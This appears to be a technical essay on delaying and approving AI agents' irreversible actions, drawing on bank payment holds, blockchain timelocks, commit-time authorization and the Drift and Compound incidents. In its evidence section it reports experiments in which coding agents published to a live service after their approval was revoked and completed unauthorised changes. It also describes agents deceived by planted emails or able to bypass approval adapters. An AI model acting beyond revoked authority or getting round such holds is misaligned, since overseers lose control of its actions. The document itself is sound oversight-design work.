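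Frontier counted scams by the date of the payment, while UK Finance counts them when the bank closes the case. UK Finance objected that Frontier's method misses many romance and investment scams because victims take so long to report them. These are the frauds the government most wanted the delay to stop.

Frontier Economics' result is also weak evidence about the delay itself, because Frontier treated the delay law as background and did not evaluate it. It identified the reimbursement requirement as a key driver of the fall in fraud, partly because fraud fell most at the firms where it had been most common. That requirement took effect only 23 days before the delay law, so their effects are hard to separate using national totals.

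Some fraud may have moved to routes that neither the reimbursement requirement nor the delay power covers, such as international payments. Losses from scams involving international payments grew from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier thought the reimbursement requirement had probably caused some of the growth in fraud outside its scope, but could not say how much.

### Longer holds in the United States and Singapore

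Other countries allow much longer holds, for narrower groups or under different authority. Rule 2165 of FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, covers customers aged 65 or over and adults whose impairments leave them unable to protect their own interests. As amended in 2022, it lets a firm that reasonably believes somebody is exploiting such a customer hold a withdrawal or a securities trade for 15 business days. The firm may add 10 business days if its own review supports the belief, and another 30 if it has reported the matter to a state authority or a court, for a total of 55 business days, or about 11 weeks.

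Within two business days, the brokerage must notify everyone authorised to trade on the account and a "trusted contact" the customer has named, except anyone it suspects of the exploitation. The trusted contact gives the firm someone else to ask when a fraudster is influencing the customer. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Give Banks Time to Investigate Suspicious Checks* (2026) describes a proposal to let US banks place extended holds on suspicious cheques and wire transfers.

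Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, passed in January 2025, lets the police decide when to restrict the accounts of people who keep trying to pay a scammer despite every warning. If the police reasonably believe that someone will pay a scammer, they can order banks to restrict that person's transactions for up to 30 days, and can extend the order up to five times. An order can go to several banks at once, to stop the victim from switching banks. Because it also restricts ordinary spending, the person can ask for access to money for legitimate needs and can appeal to the Commissioner of Police.

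### Applying this to an agent's queue

The company could also hold payments that look suspicious. A £40 payment would go through at once unless the supplier's bank details had changed in the past month. The £30,000 payment would need approval even if nothing looked wrong, because a careful fraudster will copy the supplier's usual invoice.

Holds on AI agents' actions will have to rely on different signs of suspicion from the ones banks use. A bank can compare a payment with years of the customer's habits and with millions of other payments. An agent that started last week has no such history, so even its first month-end payment run will look unusual. Specific facts about the action are more useful, such as a new account number or an instruction that came from outside the company. Software can check for these before a person gets involved.

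Each hold should also include a question for someone to answer, as the bank's does. The accounts agent's payment could be held with the note "Did this supplier change its bank?" and the name of the person who will phone to check. If the answer is yes, the payment runs immediately instead of waiting out a fixed delay.

Whom to ask about a suspect payment matters more when an agent is involved. A bank's customer may know things that the bank's records don't show, such as how they met the person they are paying. If the company asks the agent whether the supplier is genuine, the agent may simply cite the email that deceived it. The bank's own enquiry has the same problem if the agent answers the company's correspondence, because the bank's message on Friday could get a confident confirmation within a minute. The company should give the bank the finance manager's phone number and make sure the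 agent doesn't control that number.

The company should get the full reasons for a hold, because it has to make the decision. The agent needs less, because a detailed explanation could help it find a way round the hold. If a fraudster's email is steering the agent, the fraudster could also learn from the explanation what to change. It is usually enough to tell the agent that the payment is on hold and that it must not try to pay another way.

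The company has more freedom than a bank to refuse or delay a payment. A bank is holding its customer's money, so it is legally expected to make the payment within a set time unless it has grounds to stop it. The accounts agent has no claim on the company's money, so the company can turn down its proposal without proving anything. But the supplier may be honest and waiting for its £30,000, so a deadline and a prompt explanation are still worthwhile.

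The British power also doesn't cover cases where the bank suspects its own customer. Those fall under money-laundering law, which may forbid the bank from telling the customer about its suspicion. A company also needs a different procedure when it suspects its agent, rather than somebody who has deceived the agent. The reviewer can't rely on the agent's description of the payment, and has to get the invoice, the bank details and the history from systems that the agent can't change.

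## Recording a proposed action, releasing it and cancelling it

The reviewer of a held action usually reads a description of it, but the system runs the payload, which is the exact command or transaction. If the two don't match, the system runs something the reviewer didn't approve. Blockchain developers had good reason to tackle this problem early, because strangers entrust money to their software and can read its code.

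A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so no single operator can alter it. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that runs exactly as written. Somebody must still be able to adjust the settings of a service made of smart contracts or replace its faulty code, and many services, including the lending service Compound, give that power to the people who hold their tokens. According to Compound's documentation, a holder with at least 25,000 votes can propose a change. After two days of review, token-holders have three days to vote. A change that wins a majority and at least 400,000 votes goes to the timelock, which holds it for two more days, so no change takes effect in less than a week.

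*Compound V2*, by cursedid0l, explains that the timelock is the administrator of all Compound's other contracts, and that the voting contract can only make it queue, run or cancel an action. A successful vote therefore can't change an interest rate directly, which is why the timelock can enforce this wait. For the accounts agent, the equivalent is to give the database password to the queue's software but not to the agent.

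### An identifier computed from the payload

Compound's timelock takes five pieces of information about each action: the contract to call, the amount of currency to send, the function to run, the function's arguments, and the earliest time at which the action may run. It combines them into a hash, a short string that works like a fingerprint. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. ryanmmmmm's copy of the code, *timelock* (2021), shows how the contract uses it:

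1. **Queue.** The contract checks that the earliest time is at least one full delay away. It computes the hash, marks it as queued and publishes the details.
2. **Execute.** The caller supplies all five pieces of information again, and the contract recomputes the hash. It stops unless that hash is marked as queued, the earliest time has arrived, and no more than 14 days have passed since then. Otherwise it removes the mark and makes the call.
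3. **Cancel.** The contract recomputes the hash and removes the mark.

The contract stores only a record that somebody queued a command with a particular hash, not the command itself. If somebody queues a command to set one interest rate and then tries to execute a command to set another, the hashes differ and nothing runs. The contract deletes the record before making the call, so nobody can use the same record twice.

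OpenZeppelin's TimelockController is a ready-made timelock that developers build into their own services. OpenZeppelin's *Governance* describes two further inputs to the timelock's hash. One is a predecessor, an earlier action that must finish first. The other is a salt, an arbitrary value that distinguishes otherwise identical actions. Without a salt, the accounts agent's monthly £40 payment to the same supplier would have the same identifier every month, and the queue would reject the second payment as a duplicate.

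An action that can be written in two ways can have two different hashes. OpenZeppelin (2023) found this problem when it audited a version of Compound's timelock for Polygon, another blockchain. People could put a function's name in its own field or attach a code for the function to the arguments. The two versions had different hashes, so one proposal could run the same call twice. OpenZeppelin advised hashing the final form of the call. Compound left the code unchanged because it thought repeating an action there could do nothing especially malicious. Repeating a £30,000 payment could clearly do harm, so a company's queue should convert every command to one standard form before hashing it.

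A hash also can't show that a description is accurate. OpenZeppelin's voting software includes a proposal's description in the hash that identifies it, which stops anyone from rewording the description later. But a misleading description still gets a valid identifier, so reviewers need to see the payload too.

### From scheduled to done

An action in OpenZeppelin's timelock is in one of four states. It is "unset" before anybody schedules it, "waiting" during the delay, "ready" once the delay has passed, and "done" after it runs. A ready action runs only when somebody triggers it, and the timelock first checks that any predecessor is done. The accounts agent's deletion could name a backup as its predecessor. If somebody cancelled the backup, the deletion would stay blocked until somebody rescheduled the backup and it finished.

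Cancelling an action returns it to "unset". A proposer can schedule it again, but the delay restarts. OpenZeppelin's voting software, by contrast, doesn't let anyone resubmit a cancelled proposal. A company's queue should keep a record of each cancelled action, including who cancelled it and why, so that a reviewer can see when an agent repeatedly proposes the same deletion.

Timelocks differ in what happens to a ready action that nobody runs. In Compound, the action expires after 14 days. On Aave Arc, a lending market, an action can be run for five days after a two-day veto period. If nobody runs it by then, the proposal has to go through the whole governance process again. Maple Finance also accepts a scheduled call only within a set window. Actions in the original TimelockController never expire, according to OpenZeppelin's *Timelock API Reference*, which documents a newer version for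 the Sui blockchain.

| | Compound's timelock | OpenZeppelin's TimelockController | OpenZeppelin's timelock for Sui |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload at execution | The caller supplies it again | The caller supplies it again | The timelock uses its stored copy |
| Ready action that nobody runs | Expires after 14 days | Stays ready indefinitely | Expires after a set window |
| Who can run a ready action | Anyone, through the voting contract | Executors, or anyone if the developer allows it | Executors, or anyone if the developer allows it |

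An action that never expires can be dangerous. If the accounts agent's deletion became ready in November and nobody ran it, somebody could run it the following June, when the company might have started using the database again. With an expiry date, a late deletion needs a new proposal and a new check of the facts. People then have to repeat some work even when the delay was innocent.

A system also needs a consistent rule for whether an action is still valid at the exact second its window closes. OpenZeppelin's 2023 audit found that two of Compound's contracts had different rules for this, and Compound corrected the mismatch.

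### Who may propose, cancel and release

In OpenZeppelin's timelock, a proposer schedules actions, a canceller can stop them, and an executor runs them when they are ready. Compound's original timelock had a single administrator who did all three, and a voting contract later became the administrator.

The executor has the least power, because it can run an action only after a proposer has scheduled it and the delay has passed. Some services therefore let anyone execute scheduled actions, which also prevents an executor from blocking an approved change by doing nothing. A company could give this role to a simple scheduling program, so the accounts agent doesn't need it.

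The right to cancel is harder to assign. OpenZeppelin makes every initial proposer a canceller by default. It warns that this can lead to a "proposer fight", in which proposers cancel each other's actions, including any action to remove one of them. With that default, the accounts agent could cancel a proposal to remove its own access. It should be able to withdraw its own proposals but not cancel anyone else's.

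Compound's system on Polygon had no working way to cancel a queued action, even though any user could run the action once it was ready. OpenZeppelin rated this a medium-severity problem. Compound replied that the design was deliberate, because each change had already waited in the main timelock on Ethereum, where it could be cancelled, and somebody could misuse a second power to cancel.

In Compound's governance system on Ethereum, a proposer can cancel its own proposal, and anyone can cancel it if the proposer's votes fall below the 25,000 needed to propose. An early Compound guardian could cancel any proposal before it ran and replace the timelock's administrator without a vote (OpenZeppelin, 2020). The governance website Tally describes a later role that can cancel any proposal, and another proposal on the site gives this role to a community group until February 2030.

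Compound's worry about misuse matters less for the accounts agent's deletion, because if someone wrongly cancels it, the company pays for another month of storage. The company may lose its records if someone wrongly approves the deletion, so it makes sense to let many people cancel and only a few approve.

### Why a change to the delay must wait

In both Compound's and OpenZeppelin's timelocks, only the timelock itself can change the delay, so an administrator who wants a shorter delay has to queue the change like any other action and wait out the current delay.

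A change to the delay must itself wait out the current delay. Otherwise, a thief who stole a proposer's key on a service with a two-day delay could set the delay to zero and take the money a minute later. Under this rule, the change would take two days, so the thief would get the money no sooner than by queuing the theft directly. Everyone would have two days to notice either action. Compound's code also sets a minimum delay of two days, which no vote can lower without replacing the timelock.

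A change to the delay affects only actions scheduled afterwards. In OpenZeppelin's version for Sui, for example, each action's release and expiry times are fixed when it enters the queue, so nobody can release a waiting action sooner by editing the settings.

The same rule can keep honest administrators from quickly fixing a mistake. In its 2019 audit, OpenZeppelin pointed out that a mistyped delay could make the timelock unusable. If someone accidentally set the delay to 100 years, a correction would take 100 years to take effect. Compound responded by limiting the delay to 30 days.

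Other settings need the same protection. The Sui version also makes administrators wait before changing the expiry window or opening the executor role, and it rejects a window of zero, in which no action could run. A company's queue has more settings than a blockchain timelock, including the list of reviewers and the rules for which actions to hold. An agent that could edit any of these without waiting could get round the delay. The engineer who installed the queue could do the same, so OpenZeppelin advises setup administrators to give up the role once everything works.

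### One record in the accounts agent's queue

A company can build the same mechanism with an ordinary database and a small program that holds the necessary passwords. Suppose it requires approval for the deletion of the old customer records, holds the deletion for seven days, and then allows three days to run it. (These lengths are only for illustration.) The deletion is a soft delete, so the records stay restorable for another 30 days. One record in the queue could look like this:

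| Field | Contents for the deletion |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Hash of the payload, predecessor, conditions and salt |
| Payload | The complete soft-delete command, with the database's permanent ID instead of its name |
| Description | The agent's explanation, with a label saying that the agent wrote it |
| Proposer and principal | The accounts agent, for the finance department |
| Predecessor | The identifier of a job that exports a full copy |
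| Conditions | No other software has used the database for 90 days; no customer record has changed since the copy |
| Approval | Who approved which identifier, when, and whether they have withdrawn it |
| Times | Proposed, earliest release, expiry |
| State and history | The current state, with every earlier change and who made it |

The program needs only three operations:

```
propose(payload, predecessor, conditions):
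    id = hash(payload, predecessor, conditions, new_salt)
    save record(id, state = WAITING,
                ready_at   = now + delay,
                expires_at = now + delay + window)

cancel(id, person):
    require person may cancel this record
    require state == WAITING
    state = CANCELLED

release(id):
    require state == WAITING
    require ready_at <= now < expires_at
    require hash(stored fields) == id
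    require predecessor is DONE
    require a current approval of this id
    require every condition is true now
    state = RUNNING
    run(payload, request_key = id)
    state = DONE
```

There is no separate "ready" state here, because the program can check the clock to determine whether a waiting action is ready. The program must lock the record during each operation so that two copies of it can't release the action at the same time and nobody can cancel the action halfway through the checks.

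| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 2 November, 10:00 | The agent proposes the export and the deletion. The export runs at once and the deletion starts waiting |
| Monday 2 November, 11:40 | The export finishes, and a test confirms that the copy loads |
| Tuesday 3 November, 14:00 | The finance manager reads the payload and approves its identifier |
| Monday 9 November, 10:00 | The delay ends. The program repeats every check and runs the soft delete |
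| Thursday 12 November, 10:00 | The deletion would expire now if it hadn't run |
| Wednesday 9 December, 10:00 | The 30-day recovery period ends and the host starts destroying the data |

If the finance manager never replied, this deletion would expire on 12 November, though a company could choose a different silence rule.

Because the company's queue and its cloud host are separate systems, the program could crash on 9 November after sending the deletion but before recording it. On a blockchain, a failed call undoes the whole step, including the removal of the queue's mark. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) suggests attaching a key derived from the approval record to each request, so that the host can recognise a repeated request and avoid acting twice. This works only if the host supports such keys. Otherwise, a person needs to find out what happened to any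 record stuck in "running", and finding out matters more for a payment than for a deletion.

### How an approval goes stale

Suppose that on Thursday 5 November a sales manager starts using the old customer records for a campaign to win back former customers. On the following Monday, the payload is still what the finance manager approved, and the identifier still matches. But she approved the deletion because nobody was using the database, which is no longer true. A timelock that checks only the hash and the clock would still allow the deletion.

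The facts behind an approval can change before the action runs. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, and a longer delay makes it worse.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes a rule called commit-time authorization. At the moment an effect becomes permanent, at least one complete and current justification must cover exactly that effect. A justification has five parts:

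| Part | What must be true at release | For the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | An approval is in force and covers this effect | The finance manager hasn't withdrawn her approval |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | Nobody else is using the database |
| Dependencies | Every required earlier step is complete | The full copy exists |
| Binding | The request about to run is the approved one | The command has the same database ID and options |
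| Eligibility | The task that led to the action is still live | Nobody has called off the clean-up |

Some parts may be unnecessary for a particular action, but every action needs a grant and a binding.

A single justification must satisfy every requirement for releasing an action. Suppose the finance manager approves the deletion when the database holds 40,000 records. Somebody then imports 2,000 more, and a second manager reviews all 42,000 and approves, but later withdraws. A program that checks separately whether any approval is in force and whether anybody has approved the current contents would find both true, because the first manager's approval is still in force and the second manager did approve the current contents. Yet nobody now approves of deleting all 42,000 records. In logical notation, the rule is ∃J ∀s, meaning that some single justification J satisfies every requirement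 s. The faulty program checks ∀s ∃J, which allows a different justification for each requirement. Santos-Grueiro found this mistake only in cases constructed to show it, so it may be rare in practice.

The check also has to be part of the same step as the effect. Santos-Grueiro tested this on three small services with 12 cases in which an effect lacked authority. Rechecking the state of the target shortly before acting stopped only three. Checking the full justification inside the operation that made the change stopped all 12, and both methods allowed all 12 legitimate cases. In another test, a program reread the approval just before writing, but still wrote when the owner revoked the approval between the reread and the write.

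The accounts agent's approval is in the company's queue and the database is at a cloud host, so no single operation can check the approval and change the database. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the approval service issue a pass for one exact effect. The pass works once and expires soon after it is issued, and the service holding the data uses it up as part of the change. Withdrawing approval after the pass is issued may be too late to stop the action. Most cloud hosts probably don't accept such passes yet. A program that rechecks everything immediately before sending the command leaves a gap of perhaps a second, a small risk compared with seven days without any check.

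### Evidence from agent products

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories in which an agent product did something that its approval did not cover. Thirteen concerned OpenClaw, two Cursor and two Claude Code, and all of the flaws have since been fixed.

In 12 of the 17, the product ran something other than what the approval covered, even though nothing had changed since the approval. Cursor's installation dialog hid some of a command's arguments. OpenClaw let users permanently allow one exact command, then accepted the same program with different arguments. Claude Code could install a plugin from a branch that had the same name as the version the user had approved. Checking the approval again at release would not help if the queue compared the wrong things. The identifier has to cover everything that determines the effect, which is why the deletion's payload uses a permanent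 ID.

In the other five, something changed before the action was carried out. An OpenClaw user could approve running a script, and OpenClaw would later run it even if somebody had rewritten the file. In another case, OpenClaw delivered a queued action after an administrator had tightened the policy that had allowed it.

These advisories show that the problem occurs in released products, but not how often. Santos-Grueiro chose them because they fitted the pattern, and most come from one product.

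LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, has an approval step that pauses a tool call until a person responds. It then runs the call without rechecking the state of the outside world. Santos-Grueiro gave five models five tasks involving a ticket system and changed a relevant fact while each call waited for approval. In 23 runs that reached this point, LangChain made 28 changes without valid authority. With a commit-time check, the software blocked all 28. The models could not detect the problem because LangChain gave them no turn between the approval and the action.

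An agent that uses a holding queue is in the same position. When the deletion is released, the accounts agent will have finished its part a week earlier and may be working on something else.

Another experiment used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The task was to fix a bug, test the fix and publish it. After an agent read that it had approval to publish to the live service, the researcher revoked the approval without telling the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each made four attempts with no check that the approval still held, and published to the live service in all 12. In another 12 attempts with the check, no agent published to the live service. In 11 of those, the agent published to a staging service instead, for which it had separate permission, and in the other it stopped.

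None of these agents looked up the approval's status before first trying to publish, although their instructions named a command for doing so. All the code passed its tests, so a company that judged agents only by finished work would have counted the unauthorised releases as successes.

Telling the agent about a change helps a great deal if the agent still has a decision to make. In a set of 18 office and technical tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of 36 runs through an unauthorised change when it received no notice, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30. With a notice, those numbers fell to one and zero. But an owner can revoke an approval after the agent last checks it, so the system still needs to check the approval when it releases the action.

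### Changes that don't matter

The simplest way to catch a stale approval is to refuse any action whose target has changed. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured how many good actions this rule blocks.

One of their examples is an agent that wants to put a data snapshot into service. The snapshot has passed validation and is at version 17. If it then fails validation, the system changes its version to 18, and the agent should stop. If somebody only updates an audit field, the version also becomes 18, but the snapshot is as safe to use as before. The agent therefore can't tell from the version number alone whether it should stop.

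Zheng and colleagues tested 16 infrastructure operations on a PostgreSQL database, with harmful and harmless changes just before the agent's action took effect. They compared checks of different strictness:

| Check before acting | Harmless changes that blocked the action | All attempts completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Has anything in the system changed? | 100% | 29.0% |
| Has this record's version changed? | 80% | 38.1% |
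| Do the conditions for this action still hold? | 0% | 74.4% |

None of these checks let through an unsafe action when the researchers had written the danger into the conditions. The percentages depend on the mix of changes they chose, so a company shouldn't expect the same rates. The ordering should carry over, because ordinary systems update many fields unrelated to a pending action.

In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the LangChain policy tied each approval to the whole version of a ticket, and changes to a field that the agent had never read caused 16 of the 69 refusals. The owner's rule made those writes unauthorised, but they were not necessarily harmful. The 28 refusals in 23 runs therefore show that the check enforced the policy, which may have been stricter than a real company would want.

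Checking conditions protects only against dangers that the author of the conditions thought of. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that their conditions didn't mention, and the checks caught none of them. The company might list "nobody is using the database" as a condition but forget that a court could order it to keep the records.

For the deletion, I would combine the two approaches:

 check the known dangers as conditions, and also check the version of the customer records themselves, leaving out fields such as the date of the last virus scan. Santos-Grueiro found that narrowing checks in this way kept all nine harmless cases that a service-wide counter had blocked. When the version check fails, the program can send the deletion back to the finance manager with a list of what changed. A needless review costs her a few minutes, which is a reasonable price for an action that destroys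 data. For a routine and reversible action, conditions alone may be enough.

The queue should read the version number directly from the database. Zheng and colleagues also tested a check that relied on the version the agent wrote in its proposal, and it allowed unsafe changes in 4.9% of decisions. One small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different version from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the record's version after a harmful change, so the check passed. When the check used the number recorded by the software, it allowed no unsafe changes on the same proposals.

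### Guarded Commits and Cordon

*Guarded Commits* and *Cordon* are designs for checking an agent's work just before it becomes permanent. They differ in how much of the work they check and which version of the company's policy they apply.

Bindschaedler and colleagues treat each approval as an entry in a ledger that nobody can edit afterwards. The entry records the evidence that the reviewer saw, the policy version and a hash of the approved item. Only a small program called an adapter holds the credential for the irreversible action. It acts if four conditions hold:

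1. The steps that the agent's workflow actually took passed through the right kind of approval.
2. The decision was made under the policy and ledger contents that the system fixed at the start.
3. The item about to take effect has the same hash as the approved one.
4. Any reuse of an earlier decision, or any automatic approval, meets the policy's rules for it.

The ledger can also record a reviewer's edits. If the finance manager removes 20 customers from the accounts agent's batch of 400 reminders, the entry contains hashes of the original list, her edit and the final list. The adapter sends only the reminders on the final list.

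Fixing the policy at the start makes decisions easy to reconstruct later, but it suits a short task better than a week-long hold. If the company tightens its deletion policy on Wednesday, an action that started on Monday still runs under the old rules. One of the OpenClaw advisories concerned nearly the same problem. A queue with long delays should keep a record of the old policy for auditors but apply the current one at release. The four conditions also don't cover a reviewer who changes her mind.

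Chen and colleagues' Cordon checks actions against the user's current intent, the agent's current authority and the current policy. It also examines the whole task, because a harmful result can come from steps that each look reasonable. In their example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for colleagues. Reading logs and sending messages are both routine. Cordon tracks which results came from which earlier ones, so it can detect that the message derives from secret data even if the key no longer appears in the text.

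This would help with the accounts agent's emails, because a reviewer who sees one reminder in the queue may not know that a figure in it came from the payroll file. But Cordon keeps the agent's changes in a shadow copy until the task ends, and over a seven-day hold other people's work on the real files would probably start to conflict with them. It seems better to run a check like Cordon's when the agent finishes its task, then put the one irreversible step in a queue and check its authority again at release.

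The evidence for Cordon is stronger, though it still comes from a laboratory. On 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped every policy violation before it took effect, while the researchers' adaptations of existing defences stopped 14. Bindschaedler and colleagues reconstructed approval records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance, which showed that the records can be built and replayed. They did not test the design against a working approval system. The design also depends on keeping the credential away from the agent, and they note that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with the user's credentials within reach, so an agent could skip the adapter.

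## Setting the length of the delay and the emergency exception

The seven-day hold on the accounts agent's deletion was only an illustration, and some real delays, such as the UK's 72 hours for suspect payments, are hardly better justified. A longer delay gives more time to catch errors, but it also holds up good decisions and urgent repairs. A simple model can show which facts the right length depends on, though it can't determine the length itself.

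### A model with four quantities

Suppose an agent proposes an action that may be wrong. The model needs four numbers:

- p, the chance that the action is wrong
- L, the loss if a wrong action runs
- λ (lambda), the hourly rate at which a watcher would catch the error
- c, the cost of each hour of waiting

If λ is 0.1, a watcher catches roughly a tenth of the remaining errors each hour and takes ten hours on average to catch one. The share of errors that nobody has caught after T hours is e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718. The expected cost of holding the action for T hours is therefore:

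p·L·e^(−λT) + c·T

The first term is the expected loss from errors that survive the delay, and it shrinks as T grows. The second is the cost of waiting, which grows steadily. Another hour is worth waiting for as long as it prevents more loss than it costs. After T hours, one more hour prevents about λ·p·L·e^(−λT), so the best delay is the one at which this equals c. Solving for T gives:

T = (1/λ)·ln(p·L·λ/c)

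Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula applies only if p·L·λ is greater than c. Otherwise the best delay is zero, because even the first hour costs more than it saves.

An invented example has a 1% chance of error, a loss of $5 million, a λ of 0.1 per hour and a waiting cost of $200 an hour. Without a delay, the expected loss is $50,000. The first hour prevents about $5,000 of it, which is 25 times what the hour costs. The best delay is the natural logarithm of 25, about 3.2, divided by λ, or about 32 hours.

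| Delay | Expected loss from uncaught errors | Cost of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| 12 hours | $15,060 | $2,400 | $17,460 |
| 24 hours | $4,536 | $4,800 | $9,336 |
| 32 hours | $2,038 | $6,400 | $8,438 |
| 48 hours | $411 | $9,600 | $10,011 |
| 7 days | Almost nothing | $33,600 | $33,600 |

The total changes little for delays between 24 and 48 hours, so the company doesn't need to find the exact best delay. It doesn't need a precise estimate of the loss, L, either, because the best delay depends on the logarithm of L, and doubling L adds only seven hours.

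The watcher makes a much bigger difference:

| Average time to catch an error | λ | Best delay | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 | 5.5 hours | $1,300 |
| 10 hours | 0.1 | 32 hours | $8,400 |
| 100 hours | 0.01 | 92 hours | $38,300 |
| 250 hours or more | 0.004 or less | None | $50,000 |

A slower watcher needs a longer delay, but once the watcher takes more than about ten days, waiting costs more than it saves. With no watcher, λ is zero, and the company pays $200 an hour for the delay without reducing its expected loss. Cutting the average time to catch a bad action from ten hours to one would save about $7,100 per action, far more than adjusting a delay that is already roughly right.

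The accounts agent's two proposals need very different delays. Suppose deleting the old customer records has a 2% chance of being a £300,000 mistake, storage costs 20p an hour, and staff would take 200 hours on average to notice that they still need the data. The best delay is then about six weeks, which is within the range Google commonly uses for soft deletes.

For the supplier freeze, suppose there is a 30% chance that the supplier is honest, a mistaken freeze would do £5,000 of harm, and a phone call would settle the matter in five hours on average. The first hour of waiting prevents about £300 of expected harm. But if a real fraudster would collect £1,000 an hour, waiting costs an expected £700 an hour, so the company should freeze the payments at once.

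### Where the model fails

The model assumes that the watcher is equally alert at every hour. If the finance team works only on weekdays, a 32-hour delay that starts at 6 p.m. on Friday ends at 2 a.m. on Sunday, before anyone has looked at the action. The simplest correction is to count the delay in working hours and release actions only when somebody is at work to deal with the result.

It also assumes that the watcher will eventually catch every error. Suppose one wrong action in five looks right to everybody. With the same invented values, the best delay falls only from 32 hours to 30, but the total expected cost rises from $8,400 to about $18,000. Waiting longer can't reduce the extra loss. The company would need a different kind of check, such as a test run on a copy of the data.

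Unlike accidents, people adapt to the delay, which can make it less effective than past errors would suggest. A thief will choose an action that the watcher tends to miss and start it on a day when the watcher is away. Honest reviewers may also take less care over an approval if they believe somebody else will catch a mistake during the wait.

L is hard to choose because a few disasters can account for most of the damage. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, studied 601 blockchain exploits that an emergency intervention might have contained and found that fewer than 50 accounted for about 80% of the losses. (They also fit a power law to the losses, but the test result they report would normally count against that fit, so the concentration is the safer finding.) A company that uses a typical past loss as L will set its delay too short. A company should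 also wait longer than the formula recommends if the worst loss would bankrupt it, because the formula treats a 1% chance of losing $5 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $50,000.

Finally, the model only counts the benefit of catching errors, while some delays exist to give people time to leave. A proposal on Tally for Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, included the option of lengthening the delay on changes by the network's security council from three days to eight. Users would have seven days to withdraw, plus one day because the network can take that long to process a withdrawal that a user has to force through. The company could work out a notice period for its former customers in the same way, by adding up the time they need to receive a letter, ask for their data and get it.

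### Drift, five days without a delay

Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, lost almost everything it held shortly after it removed the delay on its administrators' actions. According to TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist*, Drift changed the approval rules for its Security Council, the group with administrative control, on 27 March 2026. Any two of the five members could then approve an action, and it took effect immediately. On 1 April, an attacker took over the administrator's powers and made 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes.

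Drift first estimated the loss at about $280 million, but the stolen assets later listed in its recovery update total $295.7 million. The length of the earlier delay is less certain. Choudhury's *Inside the Drift Exploit* (2026) describes it only as "typically 24 to 72 hours", and his employer sells security products for councils like Drift's. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) confirms that the delay was zero at the time of the theft and that Drift had planned the move because a council member was changing.

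The attacker had tricked two council members into signing approvals in advance, apparently by disguising them as routine. Approvals on Solana normally expire soon after signing, but these used a legitimate feature that keeps them valid indefinitely. On 1 April the attacker used them to become the administrator, removed the exchange's safety limits and withdrew the money.

A delay would have made the change of administrator publicly visible before it took effect, while the money was still in place. *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* (c4lvin, 2026) argues for at least 48 hours on changes of this kind. In the model, using the earlier values for the watcher and the cost of waiting, a possible loss of $285 million would justify waiting about 27 hours even if only one change of administrator in 10,000 were malicious. An exchange rarely changes its administrator, so a day's wait would seldom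 inconvenience anyone.

It is less clear that anyone would have used the time. c4lvin reports that the changes set off no real-time alert, and that Drift first warned its users about two hours after the attack began. By then the money was visibly missing, which is much easier to notice than a new entry in a queue. Rekt's *Drift Protocol*, an anonymous account of the theft, lists delays of 12 hours at two comparable services and one day at a third. If watchers took ten hours on average to spot a malicious change, they would catch 70% of such changes within a 12-hour delay and 99% within a 48-hour delay. If they took 100 hours on average, they would catch only 11% and 38%.

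The two deceived members might also have recognised the queued action as one they had approved and left it alone. To stop it, someone would have had to read the payload and notice that the new administrator was a stranger. That person would also have needed the power to cancel the action or a quick way to reach the other three members.

This attacker would have waited out a delay. Against such a group, a two-day delay helps only if someone discovers the attempt in that time. According to Choudhury, the group spent six months posing as a trading firm and deposited more than $1 million of its own money. BlockSec found that the council's move on 27 March invalidated the approvals the attacker had already collected, and that the attacker had replacements by 30 March.

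Drift plans to relaunch with real-time alerts and delays on all critical administrative actions. Drift will also stop council members from signing approvals that never expire, and require them to check each transaction outside the program they use to sign it. In the model's terms, the alerts raise λ and the delays give them time to work.

### Compound's seven-day repair

Compound had the opposite problem in 2021, when it had to wait a week to repair a fault it knew about. Compound rewards its users with COMP, its voting token. On 29 September, an update called Proposal 62 took effect with a bug that let some users claim far more COMP than they were due. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said in Stockhead's *‘Incredibly subtle’ Compound Finance coding flaw lets borrowers claim up to US$84m* that no administrative control could stop the claims and that any change would take seven days.

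Within hours of the discovery, a community member submitted Proposal 63, which would temporarily switch off the rewards. On 3 October, while the proposal was still in the voting process, somebody called a public function that topped up the pool of rewards. Nobody had called it for about two months, so it moved a backlog of 202,472.5 COMP into the faulty contract. Leshner explained in posts quoted by The Cryptonomist that developers had hoped to finish the repair before anyone called the function. BNN Bloomberg's *DeFi platform's mistaken token giveaway climbs to $160 million* put the total before this transfer at nearly $90 million.

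The model assumes that every hour of delay costs the same, which fits this case poorly. After the first rush of claims, waiting cost fairly little until a single call put about $70 million more at risk. Anyone delaying a repair should therefore ask what event could suddenly make the wait expensive, and whether they can prevent it in the meantime.

Compound needed a faster way to authorise the repair more than it needed a shorter timelock. Review and voting took five of the seven days, and the timelock took the other two. Proposal 63 could not have finished its vote before about 5 October, so even with no timelock it would have come too late to stop the backlog from moving on the 3rd. With the timelock but no review or vote, it could have taken effect on about 2 October.

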